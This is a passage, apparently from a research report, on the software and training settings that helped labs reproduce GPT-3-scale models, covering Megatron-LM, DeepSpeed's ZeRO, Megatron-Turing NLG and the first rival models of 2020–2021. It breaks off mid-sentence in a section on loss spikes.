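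Nvidia's advice on configuring Megatron's pipeline came too late for the earliest followers. Huawei and DeepMind had finished PanGu-α and Gopher by the end of 2020, using other software. Naver and AI21 Labs finished their models around May and June 2021, so if they used the pipeline, they probably did so before Nvidia published the advice. They could also have used Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which already combined tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, though Narayanan and colleagues put its speed at only 36% of peak, on older chips. The teams behind OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B could start with both Nvidia's code and its paper.

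### Measured speeds

The 2021 paper reports speeds for ten models of increasing size on Selene, an Nvidia supercomputer. Selene's A100 GPUs each have a theoretical peak of 312 trillion floating-point operations a second.

| Parameters (billions) | A100 GPUs | GPUs per layer | Pipeline stages | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.4 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 43% |
| 76.1 | 1,024 | 8 | 4 | 45% |
| 145.6 | 1,536 | 8 | 8 | 47% |
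| 529.6 | 2,520 | 8 | 35 | 52% |
| 1,008 | 3,072 | 8 | 64 | 52% |

Utilisation rose with size because GPUs handle large matrix multiplications more efficiently than small ones. For GPT-3 itself, Narayanan and colleagues measured 140 trillion FLOPs a second on each of 1,024 GPUs, and estimated the training time from that:

$$\frac{8 \times (300 \times 10^9) \times (175 \times 10^9)}{1{,}024 \times (140 \times 10^{12})} \approx 2.9 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 34 \text{ days}.$$

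The formula uses 8 FLOPs per parameter per token, while the usual estimate uses 6. The extra 2 come from repeating the prediction step, because Megatron saved memory by discarding most intermediate results and recomputing them when it needed them for the gradient. The published percentages include this repeated work. Without it, the largest model's figure drops from 52% to 39%, and GPT-3's drops from 45% to about 34%. The 34-day figure already includes the time for the repeated work.

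Nvidia's estimates of training time do not allow for anything going wrong. Nvidia timed each model over only a few hundred updates and trained none to completion, whereas training GPT-3 took about a hundred thousand updates. Meta later took two months to train a model of GPT-3's size on roughly as many A100s as Nvidia had assumed.

The estimate also depends heavily on the chip. Nvidia calculated that training GPT-3 would take seven months on 512 V100s. Each A100 was about three times as fast as a V100, and a lab could get that speedup by buying A100s, without using Megatron's code.

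Megatron-LM merges small operations so that the GPU spends less time moving data in and out of memory, which made GPT-3's training 19% faster. Choosing the right combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism mattered more. For a model of about 162 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, poor combinations ran up to twice as slowly as the best one, which split each layer over the eight GPUs of a server. A twofold slowdown would lengthen GPT-3's training from 34 days to more than two months and double its cost.

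Megatron's users had to set the degree of each kind of parallelism themselves, but Narayanan and colleagues published rules for doing so. The rules were to keep tensor parallelism within a server, add just enough pipeline parallelism for the model to fit in memory, and use the remaining GPUs for data parallelism. Readers could apply these rules without help from Nvidia's engineers. They still needed trial runs, or at least a calculation, to choose the microbatch size, because the best value depended on the model and the cluster, and the choice could change speed by 15%.

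### The students who copied GPT-2

The best-known judgement on how much Megatron helped is about GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it was concerned about misuse, and released smaller versions first. Shevlane's thesis describes the people who tried to reproduce GPT-2.

Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released was "basically 80% of what you need". He wrote the rest in around 200 hours, although he had never worked with this type of model. Google gave him free use of its AI chips, TPUs, worth about $43,000. He announced his copy in June 2019, but it was clearly worse than the original. Rowan Zellers, who had led work on a similar model called Grover, thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little text and probably missed some important optimizer settings.

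In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy of GPT-2 that came close to the original on most tests. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they adapted the published Grover code and kept most of its hyperparameters. They had no earlier experience with language models. They wrote to OpenAI several times for details and got no answer, so they succeeded without contact with the original laboratory, which none of Collins's laser builders had managed. Working code for a very similar model seems to have served the same purpose as the laser builders' visits.

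Gokaslan told Shevlane that, with the Megatron code and enough money, a high school student could replicate models like GPT-2. He had not used Megatron for his own copy, which ran on Google's chips. But he knew how much work the task involved, and his remark is believable for a model of 1.5 billion parameters.

### Does the remark hold at 175 billion?

The Megatron-LM code that existed when Gokaslan and Cohen replicated GPT-2 in 2019 was not suited to a model the size of GPT-3. GPT-3 is almost nine times the size that tensor parallelism could handle within a server, even with the A100 GPUs that came out later. Stretching the 2019 code over several servers would have sent its communication-heavy all-reduce sums through the slow links between them.

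The 2021 code comes much closer. It let users split a 175-billion-parameter model by entering two numbers, and the paper explained how to choose them. Megatron supplied the part that Leahy thought was beyond him. By 2024 the repository contained a script named for a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although the instructions described it as training a 345-million-parameter model on one GPU, apparently a leftover from a smaller example. A high school student might miss this mistake, which an experienced engineer would see at once.

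Copying GPT-3 would also take far more money than copying GPT-2. Gokaslan and Cohen put the cost of training their GPT-2 copy at about $50,000, while Shevlane cites an estimate of around $5 million for GPT-3's compute. Most people who could have copied GPT-2 could not afford that, and those who could would have little chance to practise. The Brown students trained ten models with some $500,000 of free computing from Google, changing the data or another detail each time, and kept the best, which was the first. Hardly anyone could afford ten attempts at GPT-3. A newcomer would have to get a run of more than a month right within the first few attempts, and Nvidia's tests of a few hundred updates did not show what to do if the loss jumped in the third week.

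So from early 2021, Gokaslan's remark also applies to splitting a model across GPUs, but not to the whole training run. Megatron handled work that would otherwise have required specialists in distributed computing.

### Why Nvidia gave the code away

Shevlane offers a commercial explanation for Nvidia's decision to publish the code. Training code for a large model has to suit a particular kind of chip, and people who build on that code tend to stay with the chip. Google gave away computing time to draw people to its own chips in the same way. Gokaslan told him that until Nvidia published Megatron, models like GPT-2 were much easier to train on Google's TPUs, because GPUs required a lot more code. Nvidia's head of research has described that side of the company's research as work that "tries to drive demand for Nvidia products".

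At Hot Chips, Nvidia listed a "low barrier to entry" and scaling to thousands of GPUs among its goals for Megatron. It did not release the trained 8.3-billion-parameter model. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity after the debate over GPT-2, but a trained model would also have done less to sell GPUs than a tool for training new ones.

Nvidia would probably have published something like the pipeline code even without GPT-3, though it might have come later or attracted fewer users. The company had released the first version of Megatron-LM nine months before the GPT-3 paper and had strong reason to keep improving it as models grew.

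### Hardware and present use

The code suits Nvidia's customers best, because the core library supports only Nvidia GPUs and the company recommends running the code on its own DGX servers with its own software package. The 2021 speeds came from Selene, a particularly good cluster in which every server had eight A100s, eight fast network cards for training traffic and two more for storage. Loading the trillion-parameter model's 13.8-terabyte checkpoint to restart training used all of Selene's storage bandwidth, a terabyte a second. Narayanan and colleagues warn that slower connections would have reduced performance, so a lab with a more ordinary cluster could run the same program but could not expect the same speed.

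Megatron's techniques are easier to move to other hardware than its code. Narayanan and colleagues note that careful partitioning and less frequent memory access help on any accelerator. Amazon Web Services maintains a separate version of Nvidia's Megatron software for its own chips, and by October 2023 had added pipeline and tensor parallelism for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Megatron has stayed in active use long after GPT-3's generation of models. Nvidia's *Megatron LM* later reported 51.4% utilisation for a 175-billion-parameter model without counting repeated work, against about 34% in 2021, so labs that waited got a considerably faster program. As of April 2026, Nvidia's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core* lists configurations for much newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 from China. These configurations show that users want to train such models with Megatron, but not that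 the models' original developers did so. Nvidia moved all development of the software into the open in December 2025. Outside developers also contribute code, including the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which added support for its Falcon-H1 design in March 2026, according to a more recent copy of Nvidia's *Megatron LM* page.

GPT-3's design has become a standard speed test. Nvidia has run it on up to 4,608 H100s, the generation after the A100, at 42% utilisation. At that rate, training on the full 300 billion tokens would take about two days.

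## Microsoft's DeepSpeed and the 530-billion-parameter model its makers trained

Nvidia's Megatron-LM fits large models into memory by splitting their calculations across GPUs. Microsoft's DeepSpeed, released in February 2020, instead kept data parallelism but removed much of the data that this method duplicates on every GPU. The two companies later combined their programs and trained a model three times the size of GPT-3.

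### Sixteen bytes per parameter

GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, but training needs eight times as much memory. For each parameter, the software stores 2 bytes for the parameter itself and 2 for its gradient. The Adam optimizer needs another 12: a 32-bit copy of the parameter and two running averages, at 4 bytes each. That makes 16 bytes, as Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculate in *ZeRO*, so a model of GPT-3's size needs

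$$16 \times (175 \times 10^9) = 2.8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes},$$

or 2.8 terabytes. This would fill 88 V100s of 32 gigabytes each, with no room for activations, the intermediate results that training keeps for computing the gradient. Microsoft's later papers count 20 bytes per parameter because they include a 32-bit copy of the gradients, which raises the total to 3.5 terabytes.

In ordinary data parallelism, every GPU stores all 16 bytes for every parameter. A V100 therefore ran out of memory at about 1.4 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2 has.

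### How ZeRO divides the memory

Most of this storage is redundant, because every GPU makes the same update with the same optimizer data. ZeRO, DeepSpeed's central method, assigns each GPU a different share of the parameters to update. It has three stages, each building on the one before.

1. Stage 1 divides the optimizer data. Each GPU updates only its own share of the parameters and then sends the new values to the others.
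2. Stage 2 also divides the gradients. Once the GPUs have computed a piece of the gradient, they send it to the GPU responsible for those parameters and delete their own copies.
3. Stage 3 also divides the parameters. Just before a layer runs, the GPUs that store its parameters send them to the rest, which delete them after use. The same exchange happens again when the software computes the gradient.

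The memory each GPU needs depends on the number of parameters, $P$, and the number of GPUs, $N$. At stage 1, for example, each GPU holds 4 bytes for every parameter (the parameter and its gradient) and an equal share of the other 12, for a total of $4P + 12P/N$ bytes.

| | Bytes on each GPU | 175 billion parameters, 64 GPUs | 175 billion parameters, 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | $16P$ | 2,800 GB | 2,800 GB |
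| Stage 1 | $4P + 12P/N$ | 733 GB | 702 GB |
| Stage 2 | $2P + 14P/N$ | 388 GB | 352 GB |
| Stage 3 | $16P/N$ | 44 GB | 2.7 GB |

Only stage 3 can fit GPT-3 on existing GPUs by itself. At stage 2, each GPU still holds all the parameters, so it needs at least 350 gigabytes however many GPUs are used. Microsoft therefore combined the earlier stages with Megatron's tensor parallelism. In its largest test, it ran a 170-billion-parameter model on 400 V100s, with each layer split across 16 GPUs. Each GPU held a sixteenth of the parameters (21 gigabytes) and a four-hundredth of the rest of the model state (6 gigabytes). That left less than 5 of its 32 gigabytes free, and the model ran only after the team moved stored activations to the servers' main memory.

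Stages 1 and 2 of ZeRO save memory without adding communication. GPUs normally average gradients in two steps. Each GPU first collects the total for one share of the gradient, and then they all exchange the results. Each step moves about $P$ numbers in and out of every GPU, for a total of about $2P$. These stages replace the second step with an equally large exchange of updated parameters. Stage 3 gathers the parameters twice and combines the gradients once, which moves about $3P$, or 50% more.

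DeepSpeed also fixes memory fragmentation. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that very large models sometimes ran out of memory with over 30% of it still free, because the free space was scattered in pieces too small to use. DeepSpeed reserves unbroken blocks in advance and copies long-lived data into them. Its users got this fix without having to know about the problem, which a lab writing its own software might have discovered only when a run crashed.

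### What Microsoft released, and when

| Date | Addition to DeepSpeed |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | ZeRO stage 1 |
| 19 May 2020 | ZeRO stage 2 and the savings on activations and scattered memory |
| September 2020 | Pipeline parallelism, for use with Megatron's tensor parallelism and ZeRO stage 1 |
| By April 2021 | ZeRO stage 3, with the option of moving data out of GPU memory |

The ZeRO paper described all three stages in 2019, but when Microsoft launched DeepSpeed with the post *ZeRO & DeepSpeed* (2020), it released code for stage 1 only and presented the other two as future work. Stage 3 arrived more than a year later in a release that combined all three, according to InfoQ (2021).

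Microsoft launched DeepSpeed together with Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model trained with it that was the largest publicly known language model at the time. According to Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* (2020), the team split each layer over four V100s, where Megatron alone would have needed sixteen. By the memory formulas, a four-way split without ZeRO needs 68 gigabytes on each GPU, more than twice what a V100 holds. ZeRO's stage 1 reduces this to about 18 gigabytes, close to what a sixteen-way split needs without ZeRO. Microsoft could therefore train with 256 GPUs instead of 1,024 at the same batch size.

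Microsoft built Turing-NLG partly from published work, using Nvidia's code for tensor parallelism and copying the hyperparameters and learning-rate schedule of Nvidia's 8.3-billion-parameter model. Training Turing-NLG on 157 billion tokens took about a twentieth of the compute used for GPT-3.

### Before the GPT-3 paper

Microsoft's *ZeRO-2 & DeepSpeed* (2020) appeared days before OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. By then, anyone could download Megatron's tensor parallelism and the first two stages of ZeRO. Microsoft had already run the two together at 170 billion parameters, though only as a speed test and without training the model to completion. Researchers therefore had a free way to fit a model of GPT-3's size into memory before most of them had heard of GPT-3.

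Training this way was slow, however. On 400 V100s, a 100-billion-parameter model ran at 38 trillion FLOPs a second per GPU, about 30% of peak, and larger models ran a little slower. Even at the smaller model's speed, training GPT-3 on 400 V100s would take eight to eleven months, depending on whether Microsoft's figure includes the repeated prediction step that saves memory. The team had aimed at roughly 100 billion parameters because it considered that size practical to train on about a thousand V100s. It estimated that a trillion-parameter model would fit in memory on 1,024 GPUs but would take more than a year to train.

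The September release of DeepSpeed made training a model of GPT-3's size more practical. Synced's *Microsoft Democratizes DeepSpeed With Four New Technologies* (2020) describes the release as combining several kinds of parallelism. By this time, Microsoft was using GPT-3's architecture as its benchmark. On 800 V100s, a 180-billion-parameter version ran at up to 49 trillion FLOPs a second per GPU. At that rate, training GPT-3 would take three to four months.

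Users still had to find a good configuration. Microsoft tried ten ways of dividing the same 800 GPUs. Using only tensor and pipeline parallelism worked but was slow, and using only pipeline and data parallelism ran out of memory. The fastest configurations balanced all three.

### Nvidia's comparison with ZeRO

ZeRO's stage 3 was simpler to adopt because a lab could use it without rewriting the model to split its layers. Narayanan and colleagues compared it with their own combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism on A100s. Speeds in the table are in trillions of FLOPs a second per GPU, and training times are for 300 billion tokens.

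| Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Speed, ZeRO stage 3 | Speed, Nvidia's method | Days, ZeRO stage 3 | Days, Nvidia's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 384 | 144 | 153 | 90 | 84 |
| 175 | 768 | 88 | 149 | 74 | 43 |
| 175 | 1,536 | 44 | 141 | 74 | 23 |
| 530 | 640 (ZeRO), 560 (Nvidia) | 138 | 171 | 169 | 156 |
| 530 | 1,120 | 98 | 167 | 137 | 80 |
| 530 | 2,240 | 48 | 159 | 140 | 42 |

In its paper, Nvidia highlights a lead of 70%, the result for each model at the middle GPU count. With fewer GPUs, the lead was 6% for the smaller model and 24% for the larger one. With the most GPUs, Nvidia's method was more than three times as fast.

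The gap grows because of how stage 3 communicates. For a 175-billion-parameter model, each GPU transfers every parameter three times per update, at two bytes each time, for a total of about a terabyte. Splitting the batch among more GPUs leaves that amount unchanged but gives each GPU less to calculate. In the 175-billion-parameter tests, the batch was always 1,536 sequences, so each GPU processed four sequences per update on 384 GPUs but only one on 1,536. *ZeRO-Infinity*, by Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021), gives a formula in which the number of FLOPs a GPU performs for each byte of parameters and gradients it moves equals the number of tokens it processes. That number fell from 8,192 on 384 GPUs to 2,048 on 1,536. An update took a little over a minute on both 768 and 1,536 GPUs, so doubling the number of GPUs did not speed up training.

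In Nvidia's method, each GPU holds only 1/96 of the smaller model. Averaging the gradients for that share moves about 7 gigabytes per update instead of a terabyte, and most of the other traffic stays on the fast links inside a server.

Microsoft had reported the opposite trend for ZeRO's stage 2, with speed more than doubling whenever the number of GPUs doubled. But the batch also grew in those tests, from 64 sequences on 64 GPUs to 1,600 on 400, because ZeRO freed memory, which let each GPU process more sequences at once. A lab following the GPT-3 recipe could not keep enlarging the batch, since the recipe fixes it at about 1,500 sequences and a much larger one can harm the model.

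Both companies also chose comparisons that favoured their own software. Microsoft claimed a tenfold speedup over Megatron, but it ran Megatron with tensor parallelism spread across servers, which Nvidia advises against. Nvidia tested stage 3 without tensor parallelism, and its engineers acknowledge that adding it might have helped.

Microsoft published its own measurements on 19 April 2021 in *ZeRO-Infinity and DeepSpeed*. An extended version of stage 3 ran at 37 to 50 trillion FLOPs a second per GPU on 512 V100s, for models of 400 billion to 20 trillion parameters. The combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism reached 48 trillion on a 650-billion-parameter model, the largest it could fit. The chips, models and software all differed from those in Nvidia's test, so the near tie does not refute Nvidia's result. The choice of method would have mattered little to a lab with a few hundred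 A100s, because at 384 GPUs Nvidia's method saved six days out of ninety.

### Megatron-Turing NLG 530B

In October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense model with 530 billion parameters. It is a useful test of how much the code mattered, because the team included engineers who had written Megatron and DeepSpeed, and it trained the model on Nvidia's Selene supercomputer. One member, Rewon Child, had also co-written the GPT-3 paper.

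*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes the training run, which combined tensor parallelism from Megatron with pipeline and data parallelism from DeepSpeed. The team split each layer across the eight A100 GPUs in a server and placed three of the model's 105 layers on each of 35 servers, so one copy of the model occupied 280 GPUs. The parameters and their training state took up 20 bytes per parameter, or 10.6 terabytes in total. That came to 38 gigabytes per GPU, about half of what each could hold.

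The team measured speed with 8, 10 and 12 copies of the model running at once. With 8 copies, or 2,240 GPUs, an update took 60.1 seconds and each GPU ran at 126 trillion FLOPs a second, 40% of peak. With 12 copies, or 3,360 GPUs, an update took 44.4 seconds, but each GPU's speed fell to 113 trillion, or 36%. These figures appear to include the repeated prediction step, and leaving it out would lower the best result to about 30%. Part of the slowdown came from the pipeline. If each microbatch was a single sequence, idle time rose from about 14% to 21% of useful time, because each copy had fewer sequences to process.

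Even this team fell short of Nvidia's published speeds. In the comparison with ZeRO, Nvidia's software had run a model of the same size about a quarter faster, at 159 trillion FLOPs a second per GPU on 2,240 of the same GPUs. Part of the difference may be because Smith and colleagues used DeepSpeed's pipeline, without the interleaving that Nvidia had added to Megatron's.

### The same recipe, enlarged

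The settings follow the GPT-3 paper closely.

| Setting | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 96 | 105 |
| Width | 12,288 | 20,480 |
| Full batch | 3.2 million tokens | 3.9 million tokens |
| Peak learning rate | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Linear rise in learning rate | 375 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
| Adam's β₁ and β₂ | 0.9 and 0.95 | 0.9 and 0.95 |
| Gradient clipping | 1.0 | 1.0 |
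| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training length | 300 billion tokens | 270 billion tokens |

Smith and colleagues chose the learning rate by plotting the rates in the GPT-3 paper against model size and extending the trend to 530 billion parameters. By publishing settings for all eight of its GPT-3 models, OpenAI thus helped even the companies with the most experience of large training runs.

They also filled in some of what the GPT-3 paper had left out. They trained in BF16 and found that the learning rate, the starting values of the parameters and Adam's settings all affected stability. They drew the starting values at random with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1/(3H)}$, where $H$ is the model's width, which gives 0.004. With a larger spread, training failed to converge. They lowered β₂ to reduce loss spikes; Brown and colleagues used the same value but did not give this reason. In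 their account of the training process, however, they do not report how many spikes, restarts or abandoned attempts there were, so other labs get little help from it when a run goes wrong.

The team trained the model on public substitutes for OpenAI's unreleased text collections. Eleven of the fifteen sources came from the Pile, a free dataset compiled by the volunteer group EleutherAI. The team also filtered two web crawls by OpenAI's method, using a classifier trained on public examples of good text, but it set the exponent in the filtering rule to 3 where OpenAI had used 9. Under the rule in the GPT-3 paper, this looser setting would keep one in eight of the lowest-scoring pages instead of one in 512.

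The finished model scored higher than GPT-3 on several tests. With examples, it got 87.2% on LAMBADA, against GPT-3's 86.4%. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, it got 84.8%, against 77.5%.

### Why it took until 2021

Cottier estimates that training finished about fourteen months after the GPT-3 paper and ten months after DeepSpeed could combine all three kinds of parallelism. Training took up only a small part of that time, since 270 billion tokens would take five to seven weeks at the measured speeds without interruptions.

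Computing power was probably a larger obstacle than code. In September 2020 Microsoft showed that DeepSpeed could fit a trillion parameters on 800 V100s, but training the 530-billion-parameter model on those GPUs would have taken eight to eleven months. The companies needed thousands of A100s, and even the smallest configuration they timed used half of Selene. Microsoft wrote in April 2021 that memory no longer limited the size of models and that progress depended on faster computation and faster links between GPUs.

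The final dataset could not have existed before January 2021, the date of one of its two web crawls. The team then had to extract the text, filter it, remove near-duplicates across all fifteen sources and delete passages that matched test questions, all steps that free training code does not handle.

The companies might have finished sooner if they had copied GPT-3, since their model took about 2.7 times as much compute. Smith and colleagues do not say when the project began or how long each part took. But the companies did not need to wait for anyone else's code, and they still took more than a year. A similar delay at another lab is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a lack of training code held that lab back.

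## The first rivals of 2020 and 2021, with and without the published code

By about the middle of 2021, four developers besides Microsoft and Nvidia had announced dense models larger than GPT-3, or at least finished training them. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, and Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, built theirs on the free American code. Huawei and DeepMind used other software and seem to have finished first. If training code had been the main obstacle, one would expect AI21 Labs and Naver to have finished earlier, but the four developers also differed in many other ways.

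The table compares their models with GPT-3. Naver has published settings only for versions up to 82 billion parameters, so its column describes the 82-billion version, except in the last row.

| | GPT-3 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo (AI21) | HyperCLOVA (Naver) | PanGu-α (Huawei) | Gopher (DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training software | OpenAI's own | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | Megatron-LM | MindSpore | JAX, Haiku |
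| Chips | V100s | over 800 GPUs | 1,024 A100s | 2,048 Ascend 910s, later 1,024 | TPUv3s |
| Layers | 96 | 76 | 64 | 64 | 80 |
| Width | 12,288 | 13,824 | 10,240 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Full batch | 3.2 million tokens | 3.2 million tokens | 1,024 sequences | 2.1 million tokens, later 1 million | 3 million tokens, later 6 million |
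| Training length (tokens) | 300 billion | 300 billion | 300 billion | about 40 billion | 300 billion |
| Months from the GPT-3 paper to the trained model | – | about 13 | about 12 (204-billion version) | 11 at most | 7 |

### Four ways to split a model

AI21 made the fullest use of the American code. In *Jurassic-1*, the white paper the company published with its model in August 2021, Lieber, Sharir and colleagues report that they built on both Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. They combined tensor, pipeline and data parallelism and divided the optimizer data among the GPUs, as ZeRO does. They cite Nvidia's April 2021 paper on combining these methods, but they trained for "many months" and probably started before it came out, so their pipeline code may well have come from DeepSpeed.

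*What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) confirms that Naver used Megatron-LM for the versions of its model up to 82 billion parameters. For Megatron, it cites only Nvidia's 2019 paper, which came out before the software had pipeline parallelism. At 16 bytes per parameter, training the 82-billion version requires 1.3 terabytes of memory, at least twice what a server with eight A100s can hold. Naver must therefore have used the newer pipeline code, written its own, or split each layer across several servers.

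Its training speed was modest. The 82-billion version took 13.4 days to train on 150 billion tokens, which works out for each GPU at

$$\frac{6 \times (82 \times 10^9) \times (150 \times 10^9)}{1{,}024 \times 13.4 \times 86{,}400} \approx 62 \times 10^{12} \text{ FLOPs a second},$$

or 20% of an A100's peak. If Naver repeated the prediction step to save memory, as Nvidia did, and one counts that work too, the figure is 27%. Nvidia reported 45% for a 76-billion-parameter model on the same number of A100s, and at that rate Naver's run would have taken eight days. The 13.4 days may include breakdowns, which Nvidia's short speed tests did not have to allow for. Even so, a large company with Nvidia's code and Nvidia's machines got well below Nvidia's speed.

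Naver may also have had help from Nvidia's engineers, beyond any published code. Naver says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it an early adopter of Nvidia's software for training language models. Early adopters can often ask the supplier's engineers for advice, although Kim and colleagues don't mention receiving any.

Huawei's software, MindSpore, offered much the same methods under other names. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe training the model on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips. They split each layer over the eight chips in a server, put four consecutive layers on each of the 16 servers in a rack, and ran one copy of the model on each of 16 racks. They chose this arrangement because the links are fastest inside a server and slowest between racks. Nvidia recommended nearly the same arrangement in its paper that month, so experienced engineers could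 evidently work it out for themselves. Huawei then released its parallel code as free software too.

DeepMind wrote Gopher's training code with Google's JAX and its own Haiku, both general-purpose tools, but took methods from the American papers. *Scaling Language Models* credits the ZeRO paper for dividing the optimizer data and Nvidia's 2019 paper for splitting the layers. Gopher's parameters and optimizer data filled 2.5 tebibytes. Each core of a TPUv3, Google's AI chip, had 16 gibibytes of memory, so storing the data required at least 160 cores.

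DeepMind's hardware made it easier to split a model across chips. Google links up to 1,024 TPUv3s into a "pod" with very fast connections, and tensor and data parallelism together added only 10% to Gopher's training time. DeepMind needed pipeline parallelism only between pods. Nvidia's customers needed it as soon as a model outgrew one server, so Google's network handled some of what they relied on Megatron's pipeline code to do.

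All four developers therefore relied on published methods, and the comparison concerns only who had to write the code.

### What they copied

AI21 followed OpenAI's recipe most closely. Lieber and colleagues used GPT-3's learning rate, batch size and training length, and raised the learning rate over the same 375 million tokens as OpenAI. They also started with batches of 32,000 tokens and enlarged them over "the first few billion tokens", but had to choose the exact pace themselves. They took their training text from public sources and tried to reproduce part of OpenAI's mixture.

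Naver wanted models of intermediate size, which it thought more practical for its services. OpenAI had published no designs between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so Kim and colleagues interpolated between the designs at those two sizes to create models with 39 and 82 billion. For their six smaller models, they used OpenAI's learning rates unchanged.

The misprints in OpenAI's table of models seem to have done little harm. Naver and Huawei both gave their 13-billion-parameter models a width of 5,120 instead of the table's 5,140. The table's figures for the 1.3-billion-parameter model are inconsistent. Naver used 16 attention heads of 128 dimensions each for that size, and DeepMind's 1.4-billion-parameter model has the same shape.

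Huawei took the basic design from GPT-3, partly because some other designs learn slowly or diverge as they grow. Zeng and colleagues based the choice on OpenAI's result and their own preliminary experiments. Knowing that one design had already worked at this size was valuable to a company about to commit 2,048 chips.

Zeng and colleagues' optimizer settings also moved towards OpenAI's as their models grew. Adam's β₂ was 0.999 for the 2.6-billion-parameter model, 0.98 for the 13-billion one and 0.95, GPT-3's value, for the largest. Weight decay rose from 0.01 to GPT-3's 0.1. They do not explain these choices, and they set the peak learning rate at only a third of GPT-3's.

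They cite OpenAI's appendix for their method of filtering web pages with a classifier, but the rule they describe is simpler. It drops every page that scores below a fixed threshold and leaves out OpenAI's random draw.

It is less clear whether DeepMind copied GPT-3's settings or arrived at similar values through its own tests. Gopher was trained on the same number of tokens as GPT-3 and has the same input length, and DeepMind's 7.1-billion-parameter model has the same learning rate and batch size as OpenAI's 6.7-billion one. *Scaling Language Models* credits the architecture to GPT-2 but does not give a source for the settings.

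### What they changed

AI21 made its model shallower and wider than GPT-3. With a fixed number of parameters, every extra layer makes all the layers narrower, and a theory published in 2020 predicted that beyond some depth this trade no longer pays. For 175 billion parameters it put the best depth at about 80 layers, against GPT-3's 96. AI21 chose 76 because the model also had to divide evenly among the GPUs. By the formula that recovers GPT-3's size, the layers contain

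$$12 \times 76 \times 13{,}824^2 \approx 174.3 \text{ billion}$$

parameters, almost the same as GPT-3's 173.95 billion. The rest of the model's 178 billion are embeddings for a much larger vocabulary.

The new shape made training only 1.5% faster but text generation up to 23% faster. A GPU can work on all parts of a wide layer at once, but it has to run the layers one after another.

Jurassic-1's vocabulary has about 256,000 entries, five times as many as GPT-3's, and includes whole phrases such as names. The model needs 28% fewer tokens than GPT-3 for the same English text, so each query costs less to process and 300 billion tokens covered about 39% more text. Both changes mainly reduced the cost of running the model, which matters to a company that sells access to it.

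The copied recipe produced a model, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, that matched GPT-3's average score of 66.7% on ten language tasks given without examples. AI21 ran the tests itself. It used GPT-3 through OpenAI's online service and had to infer which of the available models had 175 billion parameters. AI21 had also changed the vocabulary and the training text, so the equal scores do not show whether 76 layers are better than 96.

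Naver made its changes to suit Korean, which made up less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text. GPT-3's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, starts from bytes, and each Korean character takes three bytes. Korean also attaches particles to nouns and endings to verbs, so Naver used its own grammatical software to separate these before making tokens. Its tests showed that this separation affected the model's performance.

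Naver collected 562 billion tokens of training text, nearly half of them from blogs. Much of the text came from Naver's own websites, which gave the company an advantage over rivals that it could not have gotten from OpenAI's paper or Nvidia's code.

Huawei added a final "query layer", which uses the next token's position to predict that token, and halved the input length to 1,024 tokens. DeepMind encoded the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. This let it test Gopher on longer texts than it had used in training, which improved results on articles and books.

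### Unstable runs

Neither AI21 nor Naver published much about what went wrong in training. In a footnote, Lieber and colleagues list overflows, "null attention heads", hardware failures, and difficulties with parallelism that needed "solutions on top of packages such as DeepSpeed". AI21 therefore had to write its own fixes despite having both free packages. Lieber and colleagues treat the details as beyond the scope of their paper, so other users of those packages could not learn from the fixes. Kim and colleagues describe no failures.

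DeepMind gave more detail. It clipped gradients at 1.0 for small models, as OpenAI had, but lowered the limit to 0.25 for Gopher and the 7.1-billion-parameter model to keep training stable. A lab that copied OpenAI's value would have had no indication that a different model might need a lower one.

DeepMind had also expected BF16 to lose small updates and had used stochastic rounding to compensate. With ordinary rounding, an update of 0.001 doesn't change a parameter of 1, because the next BF16 number is 1.008. Stochastic rounding moves the parameter up to 1.008 at random, about one time in eight, so over many updates it rises by the right amount on average.

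The precaution did not fully solve the problem. DeepMind later recommended keeping a 32-bit copy of the parameters, which would have taken another 1.1 terabytes of memory across Gopher's chips. DeepMind also computed a few sensitive steps in 32 bits, including the final comparison of the prediction with the actual next token, and found that this made training more stable with almost no overhead.

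DeepMind published these lessons in December 2021, a year after it had finished Gopher. By then Naver and AI21 had trained their models, and Cottier estimates that Google had also trained PaLM.

Google also had to find its own remedy for loss spikes when it trained PaLM. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting the batch size during training, the loss spiked roughly 20 times. Each time, the team went back to a checkpoint about 100 updates before the spike and skipped the batch of text that had triggered it, a procedure the GPT-3 paper did not describe.

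Researchers can explain spikes in very small models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, whose product has to match a target. If the product is off by $e$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, one update changes the error to roughly

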